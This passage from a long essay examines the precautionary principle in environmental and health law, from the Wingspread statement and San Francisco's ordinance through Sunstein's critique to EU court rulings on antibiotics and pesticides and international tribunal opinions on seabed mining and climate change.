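The last demand is to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. The organisers' model was a 1989 Massachusetts law that required firms using any of about 900 industrial chemicals to look regularly for ways to use less. Firms did not have to adopt what they found, but many did because waste is expensive. Between 1990 and 1995 the firms cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their use of the chemicals by 20 per cent.

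### Harm of any size

The Wingspread statement has no damage threshold, so even a threat of slight or easily repaired harm triggers precautionary measures. For example, it would apply to a new road salt that might brown grass verges for a season.

According to the handbook, the reason is that a threshold of serious or irreversible harm ignores small harms that add up. Forty factories may together ruin a river even though each releases too little solvent to matter on its own, and a regulator who applied the threshold to each factory separately would never act. This is a good argument against judging the factories one at a time, but a weaker one against having a threshold, since the regulator could apply it to all forty together. Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, a commentary on the statement, wanted to go much further and regulate whole classes of chemicals, such as all chlorinated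 substances, based on what scientists know about the class.

Starting the process doesn't mean banning the salt, because the handbook's procedure takes severity into account. The first step is to rate the possible harm from negligible to catastrophic and consider how easily people could reverse it. A project with substantial benefits might continue if the threat is not great and more study could reduce the uncertainty. The statement itself has no such grading, however, and places the same burden of proof on the seller of road salt as on the maker of a new nerve poison for insects.

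### San Francisco puts the threshold back

San Francisco was the first American city to adopt the principle as general policy. Raffensperger, a Wingspread organiser, helped form the coalition that campaigned for the ordinance, and the city's Board of Supervisors passed it 8 to 2 in June 2003, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a review for Hawaii's legislators (Takeuchi, 2004).

San Francisco's ordinance, the *Precautionary Principle Policy Statement*, has two triggers. The first closely follows Rio. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage to people or nature", the city may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as sufficient reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The second requires only "reasonable grounds for concern", with no damage threshold, to start a search for the least threatening alternative. If a floor cleaner might irritate the skin, officials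 should look for a milder one, though they could still cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone a costlier measure.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Environment Code and Precautionary Principle Policy* (2003) is stricter than Wingspread in one respect, since the city must select the alternative with the least potential threat, not just examine it. But a later section removes most of this requirement's force, because it only "encourages" officials to consider the principle. It imposes no specific duties on them and gives no basis for a court order, so nobody in San Francisco could use the policy the way Environment East Gippsland used Victoria's timber code.

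The city also softened the burden of proof. In 2002 Jared Blumenfeld, the head of its environment department, was promoting a draft purchasing law that would have covered about $800 million of spending a year. In the Ecology Center's *Precautionary Tale* (2002), he described it as "shifting the burden onto the bidder" to show that products were not harmful. The 2003 ordinance only requires the proponent to supply complete and accurate information, and the public and the government then choose among the options.

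At the end of 2004, Takeuchi could find no decision that the ordinance had changed. A city official blamed short staffing and a new mayor with other priorities. A purchasing ordinance followed in 2005. The San Francisco Commission on the Environment's *San Francisco Precautionary Principle Ordinance Three-Year Report* (2006) lists the results as ten priority product categories and new environmental terms in the contracts for janitorial paper, cleaners and lighting. The city also asked the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider safer alternatives when it reviewed 16 pesticides. For one of them, the snail bait metaldehyde, the EPA compared the alternatives, found some that worked as well and were clearly safer for pets, and decided to restrict metaldehyde greatly.

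These are sensible decisions, but few of them involved much scientific uncertainty. Metaldehyde was already one of the most commonly reported causes of dog poisoning, and the supervisors' findings cited a study in which chemicals injured six in every hundred janitors each year. Lawyers would call most of this prevention rather than precaution. The record shows that a city can compare products without first proving serious harm, and that it sometimes finds a better one by doing so. It offers little evidence of how the ordinance would work if the harm were in doubt and the safer option were expensive.

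Berkeley adopted a similar policy with the same damage threshold but left out the words "cost effective". Its officials therefore cannot use uncertainty as a reason to postpone a measure, even an expensive one.

### California's regulators

The state's environmental agency, Cal/EPA, had set up an advisory committee on environmental justice in 2001 to deal with pollution that falls most heavily on poor and minority communities. The committee's co-chair, Diane Takvorian, had been at Wingspread. In 2003 the committee recommended that regulations prevent harm when there is "credible evidence" that it is occurring or likely to occur. In February 2005 Cal/EPA approved a definition of precaution for its pilot projects that requires a "reasonable threat of serious harm", based on the best available science and other relevant information. EHC, the environmental group that Takvorian directed, reproduces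 both texts.

The regulators added a damage threshold that the committee had not asked for. They dropped Rio's "irreversible", so a permanent but minor loss does not count. To cover small harms that add up, they separately defined "cumulative impacts" as the combined effects of all the pollution in an area. In principle, this addresses the forty factories better than abolishing the threshold would. In practice, the work on cumulative impacts came first. Alexeeff, Faust and colleagues (2010), in *Cumulative Impacts*, proposed a method for ranking communities by their total burden and left precaution to a later document.

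### Sunstein's objection

Two weeks after the mayor signed San Francisco's ordinance, De Alessi (2003), in *Precautionary Principle a Risky Gambit*, complained that reducing a risk can be judged worthwhile only by weighing it against the risks of not taking certain actions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) had already taken this objection further in *The Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

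Sunstein defines a strong precautionary principle as one that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. The Wingspread statement is one of his main examples. His quotation omits the word "fully" before "established scientifically", which makes the statement look more extreme than it is, but his argument doesn't depend on the omission.

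The argument is that regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of a new drug protects some patients from side effects but deprives others of a cure. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. If any plausible threat of harm triggers the principle, these threats do too, and the principle then forbids the same regulation it requires.

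In Sunstein's arsenic example, the US government was deciding in 2001 whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause over 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Sunstein cites three estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death through lost income: $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million would lead to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Depending on which figures are right, the stricter limit could prevent about 96 deaths a year on balance or cause about 23. The EPA also feared that higher water bills would drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

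Under Wingspread's wording, both the old and new arsenic limits raise a threat of harm to human health, the new one because regulatory spending may cause deaths by lowering incomes. Sunstein concedes that researchers dispute this link. But the principle calls for precaution about arsenic even though that evidence is disputed, so its supporters can't easily dismiss the evidence about income for being disputed.

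Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to believe that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, they can easily picture a poisoned well but are less likely to notice deaths caused by higher water bills, because nobody can identify the victims.

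### Comparing the alternatives

The Wingspread organisers anticipated part of this. Tickner and colleagues mention the criticism that precaution leads to more hazardous activities, and reply that "alternatives to a threatening activity must be equally well examined". They apply the rule to a leaking landfill. Closing it would stop the leak, but the town might then have to burn its waste, and the fumes would also be a substantial problem. So the town might study the leak further or cap only the leaking sections. Katie Steele defends a similar view in *The precautionary principle*. In her account, the principle guides how people set up a decision, including which options and outcomes they consider, but doesn't replace the usual rules for making it.

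This ends the paralysis, because a comparison can always produce a choice even if every option is risky. It works best where one option is better in nearly every way, as with the snail bait. For arsenic, a regulator could consider a limit of 20 parts per billion, or help small water systems pay for treatment so their customers don't turn to wells. But if the choice is still between 10 and 50, "least potential threat" doesn't settle it, because the ranking depends on which estimates the regulator believes.

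Under this reply, officials would also examine every option equally, including doing nothing, which is roughly what Sunstein recommends when he asks regulators to take a wide view of the risks. That leaves little of the strong principle except the burden of proof, and it is unclear whether the water company or the agency proposing the costly rule would carry that burden for arsenic. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the burden for another reason, which is that it requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. That is an advantage when 43 per cent of major chemicals have no basic toxicity data, and Sunstein's objection does little to undermine it.

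### Thresholds and a consistency rule

Another solution is to restrict what triggers the principle. Sunstein himself calls Rio's version unobjectionable, and he later proposed a separate principle for irreversible harm. A damage threshold removes conflicts in which the harm on one side is trivial. If a weed killer might poison a town's water supply, the sore backs of gardeners who must weed by hand no longer count against banning it. The threshold doesn't resolve the conflict over arsenic, where people may die on either side.

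Requiring a minimum level of evidence helps more, provided that the level is higher than the bare plausibility Sunstein already allows. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency rule that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution it would also forbid. If the trigger is a plausible worst case in which people die, the principle supports the stricter arsenic limit but also forbids it, because of the deaths from lost income. This version therefore cannot justify the limit. If the trigger is instead good evidence that something kills people at all, arsenic meets it, since the dispute is about how dangerous low levels are. Lost income does not, because researchers still dispute whether it causes deaths. The stricter limit then satisfies Steel's rule, unless there is equally good evidence that people would switch to contaminated wells, in which case the agency would also have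 to address the wells.

The rule removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how much evidence to require, and that decision can determine the outcome. An official who wants the stricter limit could choose a standard that the evidence on arsenic meets and the evidence on the income effect does not. Setting the standard before looking at the case would prevent this. It would not help with nuclear power and coal if the evidence against both were good, because every available measure might then be inconsistent and the principle would give no guidance.

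Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, accepts a much narrower principle in return for clear guidance. In a 2006 paper he proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes they could hardly accept under the other options. Only realistic outcomes count, which excludes Manson's merely conceivable catastrophes. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that this captures people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. Where Gardiner's conditions hold, his principle avoids the paralysis. They don't hold for arsenic, where the cautious option may itself kill people, and they would rarely hold for the everyday hazards that the Wingspread participants had in mind.

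## Antibiotics, pesticides and the European Union courts

European Union law has no damage threshold. Its limits on precaution concern what evidence an authority needs and how much risk it has decided to accept. Article 191(2) sets neither limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a working test in 2000, and the EU's courts adopted most of it in 2002 in a dispute over antibiotics in animal feed.

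### The Commission's communication of 2000

The European Commission issued *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) to clarify when officials could act on incomplete science and to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. It sets three requirements for relying on the principle. Someone must have identified a potentially harmful effect, scientists must have evaluated the risk as fully as they can, and the risk must still be too uncertain to determine.

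The evaluation normally has four steps: identifying the hazard, working out what harm it does at what dose, estimating exposure, and combining the results to estimate the risk. Scientists should attempt all four and record how uncertain each is. A ministry that banned a food dye because of a newspaper story would fail this requirement, even if the dye later proved poisonous. But the ministry would not need proof that the dye causes illness, or a figure for how likely illness is. It could also rely on a minority of scientists if they were credible and reputable, much as Preston later allowed in *Telstra*.

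Meeting these requirements permits action but doesn't compel it. An authority may ban the product, but it may also fund research, warn the public or do nothing. The Commission lists five conditions for any measure:

- It must be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- It must not discriminate, so officials have to treat comparable situations alike.
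- It must be consistent with what officials have done in similar fields where scientists have all the data.
- Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. They may count non-economic matters, such as whether the public would accept an option, and should give health more weight than money.
- Officials must review it as the science develops.

The review has no fixed deadline. A measure may stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, which could be decades. The Commission also says that research must continue in the meantime, and that authorities shouldn't be able to blame their budgets for long delays.

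The Commission took a more moderate position on the burden of proof than the Wingspread participants did. Lawmakers have already placed the burden on companies that sell medicines, pesticides or food additives by requiring approval before sale. An authority may shift the burden for other products in particular cases, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

### Virginiamycin

For many years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed because the animals grew faster and needed less food to reach slaughter weight. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that the practice would breed resistant bacteria and that the resistance could pass to people, notably through food. Drugs that doctors needed for dangerous infections might then stop working. According to a court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary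 pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), nobody had proved the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in people when the EU acted.

The main dispute was over virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use on people, and bacteria that become resistant to one streptogramin may resist the others. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed because of a report by its veterinary laboratory. According to Olivier Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the laboratory admitted that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so there was no acute threat to public health. It was concerned that they might need to later, and that the feed additive would make resistance more likely.

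The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether Denmark was right to ban virginiamycin. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said that a full risk assessment would need quantitative evidence of how much resistance was passing from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, which gave further evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

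In December the Council of Ministers banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. BioCentury's *An ounce of precaution* (1998) reported that 12 of the 15 ministers supported the ban. Four other growth promoters stayed on the market, and a British minister explained in Hansard (1999) that they were unrelated to any antibiotic then used as a treatment. The Council called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer asked for a suspension, but on 30 June 1999, the day before the ban took effect, the Court of Justice of the European Union (1999) announced that the request had failed because economic interests could not outweigh public health.

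In the main case, Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and had acted from political expediency. The Court of First Instance, which became the General Court in 2009, rejected the claim in September 2002. It first held that the committee's role was only advisory, so the Council could reach a different conclusion. But an institution that departs from such advice must give specific reasons, of at least the same scientific level as the opinion it rejects.

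The court found that the Council had met this standard. The Council had relied mainly on matters that the committee had analysed, and it also had the rat study and other research on how resistance spreads. The World Health Organization and other bodies had recently recommended ending the use of such antibiotics in feed, at once or in stages. The committee wanted to know how much resistance was passing to people before anyone imposed a ban, but the Council thought the possibility of it passing was enough, given the treatments doctors could lose.

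The rat study was harder for the court because the committee had never issued a proper opinion on it. The committee's remark that the study contained nothing new did not count as one, since the committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons. The national officials who had discussed the study were not an independent scientific body either. The court said that institutions may act without the committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but found that this case qualified because the institutions already knew enough to assess the study themselves. This reasoning was generous to the Council, because most institutions would claim to know enough to assess a study that supports their position.

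Pfizer also argued that resistance would do little harm even if it spread. It said that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, and that resistant bacteria caused illness only in people with weak immune systems. The court answered that the Council had to consider the whole Community, not just Denmark, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting the most vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. It also called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" and held that this justified protecting drugs that doctors still rarely used.

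The Court of First Instance decided a companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), on the same day. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking the committee about it. The court upheld that ban too, holding that enough was known about related antibiotics for the Council to exclude from feed every antibiotic that doctors also used on people.

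### Mere conjecture and supported risk

The court agreed with Pfizer on one point, that the Council could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach" to risk, founded on "mere conjecture" that nobody had scientifically verified. The data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk. The court reasoned that nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed poses no risk now and never will, so an authority could ban anything if a hypothetical risk were enough.

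The test's two requirements, that an authority must verify a risk but need not prove it, are consistent if the evidence has to support each step by which the harm would occur, but not show how often it occurs. Virginiamycin would harm people only if bacteria in animals became resistant, the resistance passed to bacteria that infect people, and doctors then needed a streptogramin. Scientists had some evidence for each step, but they did not know how much resistance was transferred, which is what the committee had asked for. If the Danes had argued only that bacteria adapt to everything and so might one day adapt in some dangerous way, their case would have been conjecture.

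This is close to the "reasonable scientific plausibility" that Preston required in *Telstra*, and in both systems the minimum evidence is a matter of judgment. The Luxembourg court gave no figure or checklist for "adequately". Its test excludes fears with no research behind them, such as those about the Sydney phone mast, but is much less useful when respectable scientists have partial evidence and disagree about what it means. Most disputes that reach a court are like this.

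### Slimming pills, maize and cockles

Two months after *Pfizer*, the same court extended the principle to medicines. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, and their makers sued in the cases known as *Artegodan*. The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law, which was a large step because the treaty mentions precaution only in connection with the environment. The court said the principle requires authorities to prevent "specific potential risks" to public health, safety and the environment, and to put protecting them ahead of economic interests.

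The Commission still lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* explains that the Commission's decisions of 2000 rested on exactly the same data as a 1996 decision that had let the drugs stay on the market, and that its assessment of the acceptable risk had not changed either. An authority may act on incomplete evidence, but it needs a reason to interpret the same evidence differently four years later. On appeal in 2003, the Court of Justice upheld the result on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the drugs, so it did not review the lower court's reasoning on precaution.

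In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, also in 2003, the Court of Justice applied the same minimum standard of evidence to national governments. Italy had suspended trade in foods made from several types of genetically modified maize. Their makers had used a simplified procedure, meant for foods substantially equivalent to existing ones, that did not require a full risk assessment. The court held that a country could restrict such foods without completing a full assessment itself, but only if it had specific evidence of a potential risk rather than unverified suppositions. Osborn quoted this judgment in the Brown Mountain case.

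In all these disputes an authority had to defend its evidence for a restriction, whereas *Waddenzee* (2004) concerned a permission. The Dutch government had licensed mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal wetland, and conservation groups objected. EU nature law lets authorities approve a project in such a place only if they have ascertained that it will not harm the site's integrity. The Court of Justice read this rule in the light of the precautionary principle and held that authorities may approve a project only where no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will cause no such harm, apart from a narrow exception for projects of overriding public interest.

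Suppose one respectable but inconclusive study suggests that dredging for cockles starves wading birds. In a case like *Pfizer*, that study might allow a ministry to restrict dredging. Under *Waddenzee*, it could prevent the ministry from licensing dredging, because it raises a reasonable doubt that nobody has resolved. This stricter rule comes from the wording of the nature law, so a court could not impose it on every activity in the EU.

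### When an approval is too lenient

Pesticides also need approval, and Sweden challenged the Commission's approval of paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill birds and hares. The Commission had approved it on the basis that farm workers would be safe if they followed good working practices. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* reports that, in the models Sweden relied on, workers' exposure was 4 to 100 times the legal limit. Even workers who wore gloves to handle or spray the product could be exposed to 60 times the limit. For birds, the law normally required a safety ratio of at least 5, but the Commission's own studies gave only 2.

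In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the approval of paraquat. It held that "solid evidence" which reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to justify refusing approval, even if it doesn't settle the scientific question. The Commission also had to establish beyond a reasonable doubt that its restrictions would make the use of paraquat meet the law's safety requirements. It failed to do so because a study from Guatemala and another from France showed exposure above the limit.

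France had less success with a similar argument in 2011. The Commission had relaxed its controls on sheep and goat flocks affected by a group of brain diseases that includes mad cow disease. France pointed to scientific doubts about the tests and about whether the diseases could pass from the flocks to people. The General Court examined the evidence at length, repeatedly described the risk as low or extremely low, and upheld the change. Unlike Sweden, France had no numerical limit in the legislation to rely on, which probably explains much of the difference.

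In *Blaise* (2019), the Court of Justice considered whether the EU's system for approving pesticides breached the precautionary principle. Activists in Ariège, in south-west France, had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in shops and argued at their trial that it did, and the French court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The activists objected, among other things, that manufacturers supply the studies on their own products. The Court of Justice answered that authorities must assess those studies independently and take other evidence into account, and it found nothing that made the legislation invalid. It also held that lawmakers must design the rules so that authorities get enough information to assess the risks properly. Leonelli points out that authorities may still apply sound rules badly, and that a challenge to the rules cannot correct this.

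### The bee cases and the standard formula

In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled on Danish restrictions on foods with added vitamins, using a formula for scientific uncertainty that it has repeated many times since. Under this formula, restrictive measures are justified where studies are too few, too inconclusive or too imprecise to determine a risk with certainty, but the likelihood of "real harm" persists if the risk materialises.

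The formula mattered in the appeal over neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. In 2013 the Commission restricted three of them because of evidence that they harmed bees. The manufacturer Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for a more complete assessment. The Court of Justice rejected its appeal in 2021, reasoning that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment when the situation is uncertain by definition. These insecticides already had approval, so the precautionary principle also applies to products that authorities once considered safe.

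BASF, which sold another insecticide, fipronil, had won most of its case in 2018. The General Court annulled restrictions on fipronil, despite the evidence about bees, because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. The Commission's communication requires that comparison, and the courts hold the institutions to their own guidelines. The Commission could have met the requirement with a fairly short analysis.

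### Judgments of 2025

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled on cypermethrin, an insecticide that the Commission had reapproved in 2021. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses such risks for the EU, had raised what it calls critical areas of concern. According to the environmental law group ClientEarth, these included high risks to honeybees, aquatic life, and other insects and similar creatures outside the field. The Commission relied on conditions meant to reduce these risks. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe asked the Commission to reconsider, and sued when it refused. The General Court dismissed the case in 2024, and PAN Europe appealed.

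The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* gives the group's account of the court's reasons. The Commission has to explain in detail why it renews a substance that EFSA has serious concerns about, and it can't rely on protective measures that nobody has shown to be realistic. One condition of the renewal assumed that farmers could cut spray drift by 99 per cent. The court also faulted the failure to examine the long-term toxicity of a complete product, which contains ingredients besides cypermethrin.

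The judgment supports the duty to give reasons more than it supports precaution. One of the group's complaints directly invoked the precautionary principle over missing data on whether cypermethrin disrupts hormones, but it was not among the four complaints that the court went on to decide itself. The approval also remained in force, because the court annulled only the refusal to reconsider it. The Commission answered the group in July 2026, in its *Décision de la Commission relative à la demande de réexamen interne* (2026). In *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, PAN Europe complains that the Commission has begun a long administrative procedure and still has not banned the substance.

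A month before the cypermethrin ruling, the General Court decided three cases about pesticides whose approvals were running out. While it worked on renewals, the Commission had extended the approval of glyphosate four times, boscalid five times and dimoxystrobin six times. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025) summarises the rulings. Extensions must be exceptional, and the Commission must work out how long each renewal will take. It must also check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for instance by supplying poor data. Without that check, a company that submits weak studies could keep its product on sale for longer than one that submits good ones.

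### Where gravity enters

The communication mentions risks that "may have serious consequences", but the Commission doesn't make seriousness a condition of acting. The "real harm" in the standard formula is the nearest thing to a damage threshold, and it is low. The seriousness of a harm instead affects how much risk the authorities accept and how strict their measures may be.

Under *Alpharma*, authorities decide how likely and how severe a harm must be before society should no longer accept the risk. They may consider the harm's severity and extent, how long it would last, whether it is reversible, and whether it would appear only after a delay. Preston's factors in *Telstra* are very similar, but an Australian court uses them to decide whether the precautionary principle applies at all, while the EU institutions use theirs to choose a level of protection. Under the treaty, that level must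 be high but need not be the highest technically possible. The Council could therefore refuse to accept even a modest chance of losing the streptogramins, since resistance is so hard to undo.

Proportionality is the other control, and in EU law it includes a duty to choose the least burdensome suitable measure. Suppose inconclusive but respectable studies suggested that one sunscreen might cause a passing rash and another might cause birth defects. Rio's damage threshold would exclude the rash. EU law would let a regulator act on both, but the regulator could probably justify no more than a warning label for the first sunscreen, while it might well ban the second.

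This arrangement lets officials take low-cost measures against small harms and avoids arguments over whether a harm is "serious" enough to consider. But it relies on the courts to stop authorities from overreacting, and they rarely do. In agricultural policy, where the feed cases arose, a court will strike down a measure as disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate".

### How far the courts should defer

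Judges show the same restraint towards the science. They ask whether an institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and they won't replace its assessment of complex facts with their own. Companies that challenge a restriction therefore usually lose. Leonelli argues that challengers who want more protection also face a difficult test, because they generally have to show that the risk is very high, as Sweden did. In her 2021 article, paraquat was the only such challenge to have succeeded on the basis of precaution. In the French case, the judges established that the risk was low but did not ask whether it was worth taking, which Leonelli considers the central question of the precautionary principle.

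Leonelli nonetheless considers the courts' approach legally sound, because deciding what risk is acceptable is a political choice. The judges in *Pfizer* gave the same reason for letting the Council overrule its experts. They said the scientific committee had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Segnana agrees that when scientists are uncertain whether a risk is real, they should not be the ones to decide whether society should accept it. Judges are also unelected, so they are no better placed to make that decision.

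That answer is a good one on the acceptable level of risk, because no experiment can determine how many bees a society should be willing to lose for a larger harvest. It is weaker on the facts, where the courts also give the institutions some discretion, because an institution can then present a political decision as a scientific finding. The cypermethrin case suggests a way to limit this. Whether farmers can cut spray drift by 99 per cent is a factual question, and a court can require evidence for the figure while leaving the political choice to the institutions.

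## Seabed mining, climate change and hormone-treated beef before international tribunals

The EU courts apply one body of legislation and can annul a decision that breaks it. International tribunals instead settle disputes between states, or advise on what states must do, under whatever treaties those states have accepted. In environmental cases they usually ask whether a state did too little about a threat, and in trade cases whether it did too much, so the minimum evidence they require differs.

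### The sponsor's duty in seabed mining

A company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state must do to control the company. The chamber answered in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

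The Authority's rules on exploring for two kinds of mineral deposit required sponsoring states to apply Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The chamber held that the rules had made this non-binding principle a binding obligation. It also noted that the principle's second sentence applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures.

The chamber then went beyond the Authority's rules, as a commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out. Sponsoring states owe a general duty of due diligence, which means they must make their best efforts to prevent damage but need not guarantee that none occurs. The chamber called precaution "an integral part" of this duty, even where the Authority's rules do not apply. When evidence about an activity's possible impact is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks",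 a state that disregards those risks breaches the duty.

The damage threshold here looks lower than Rio's, though the same may not be true of the rest of the trigger. The chamber did not repeat "serious or irreversible" when it described the general duty. Suppose one survey suggests that a test machine would stir up enough sediment to smother a patch of sponges, which would grow back within three years. The sponsoring state could argue under Principle 15 that the damage is neither serious nor irreversible, but the general duty would still require it to take the survey into account.

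The evidence requirements are harder to compare because Rio states no minimum. The chamber set one but did not explain what makes an indication plausible. "Indications" could well be a lower standard than the scientific plausibility that Preston required in *Telstra*.

The chamber's low threshold is easier to defend because the duties it triggers are also modest. A state must not disregard the risk, but it need not stop the mining, and it must take more care as the danger grows. The chamber considered prospecting generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than extraction. The sponge survey might therefore justify only extra monitoring of a single test, but much stricter limits on a commercial mine.

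The chamber cited in support a 1999 ITLOS order, made after Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Although the judges could not conclusively assess the two sides' scientific evidence, they ordered urgent measures and told all three countries to act with "prudence and caution".

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

A group of small island states later asked the full tribunal what the law of the sea requires of states that emit greenhouse gases. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution, but it does not mention precaution. In its advisory opinion, ITLOS (2024) found the precautionary approach implicit in the Convention's idea of pollution, which includes potential as well as actual harm. The tribunal said states "must apply" the approach where scientific certainty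 is missing.

The tribunal added that precaution was "all the more necessary" because greenhouse gases may cause serious and irreversible damage to the sea. Principle 15 applies only when damage that severe is threatened, whereas the tribunal treated precaution as already required and used the severity to make it stricter, which is closer to the approach in EU law. The tribunal therefore called the standard of due diligence "stringent".

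It also tightened the 2011 wording. States now fail in their duty if they disregard a risk or do "not adequately account for" it. In 2011, a government that had commissioned a risk study and then shelved it might have argued that it had not disregarded the risk, but that argument would be much weaker today.

Climate change is a poor test of precaution because little of the relevant science is in doubt. The tribunal relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has very high confidence that the risks escalate with every increment of warming. A duty to prevent known harm would have led to much the same result. The tribunal's remarks about uncertainty could matter more for marine geoengineering, such as adding minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The tribunal said only that such a scheme would break the Convention if it turned one type of pollution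 into another.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its own advisory opinion on climate change at the General Assembly's request. It started from the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. "Significant" is a lower threshold than "serious". The UN's International Law Commission uses it for harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious. Whether a risk is significant depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm combined.

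The Court also counted harm that builds up from many sources, even if no single source matters much. This is the forty factories problem, which led the Wingspread organisers to reject a damage threshold. The Court kept the threshold and applied it to the combined harm.

Under the opinion, states are "required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action. The Court then agreed with the seabed chamber that a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is that reliable evidence obliges a state to take measures, while plausible indications oblige it at least to investigate the risk and give it proper weight.

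Even the lower level differs greatly from the standard in the Trail Smelter award of 1941, which the Court quoted. That tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury before holding a state responsible for fumes crossing the border.

According to the Court, states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess how likely and how serious a harm is, so they can't avoid their obligations by not investigating, though a state without the resources to investigate may have an excuse. The Court also advised "prudence and caution" with technologies that reduce one risk but create others. Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own. The Court's advice brings those risks into the assessment but doesn't answer his objection.

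### Who had to prove what about the pulp mill

None of this shifts the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice over pulp mills on the river that forms part of their border. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in the two countries' river treaty reversed the burden of proof, so that Uruguay would have to show that the one operating mill was safe. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could do that.

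The International Court of Justice (2010) agreed with Uruguay that precaution did not reverse the burden of proof, though it might be relevant to interpreting the treaty. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to negotiate before allowing construction, but that Argentina had not proved the mill was polluting the river.

The Court said so little about precaution in its judgment that one of its judges objected. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, he wrote that both countries had invoked environmental principles, including precaution, and that he could not understand why the Court had passed over them.

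The ruling is stricter on claimants than the Brown Mountain judgment, in which the burden of proof shifted to VicForests partway through. Argentina bore that burden throughout, so it would lose if neither country had good data on the river.

However, the later opinions make a claimant's task easier by changing what it has to prove. A country in Argentina's position could now try to show that its neighbour ignored plausible indications of a risk. Internal memos and an unanswered letter from a fisheries institute might be enough for that, whereas proving that a particular mill harmed a particular river can take years of sampling.

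### Article 5.7 and provisional measures

Trade disputes start from the opposite complaint, that a country has used a doubtful risk as an excuse to keep out imports. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, one of the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. WTO members must base these rules on a risk assessment and may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence".

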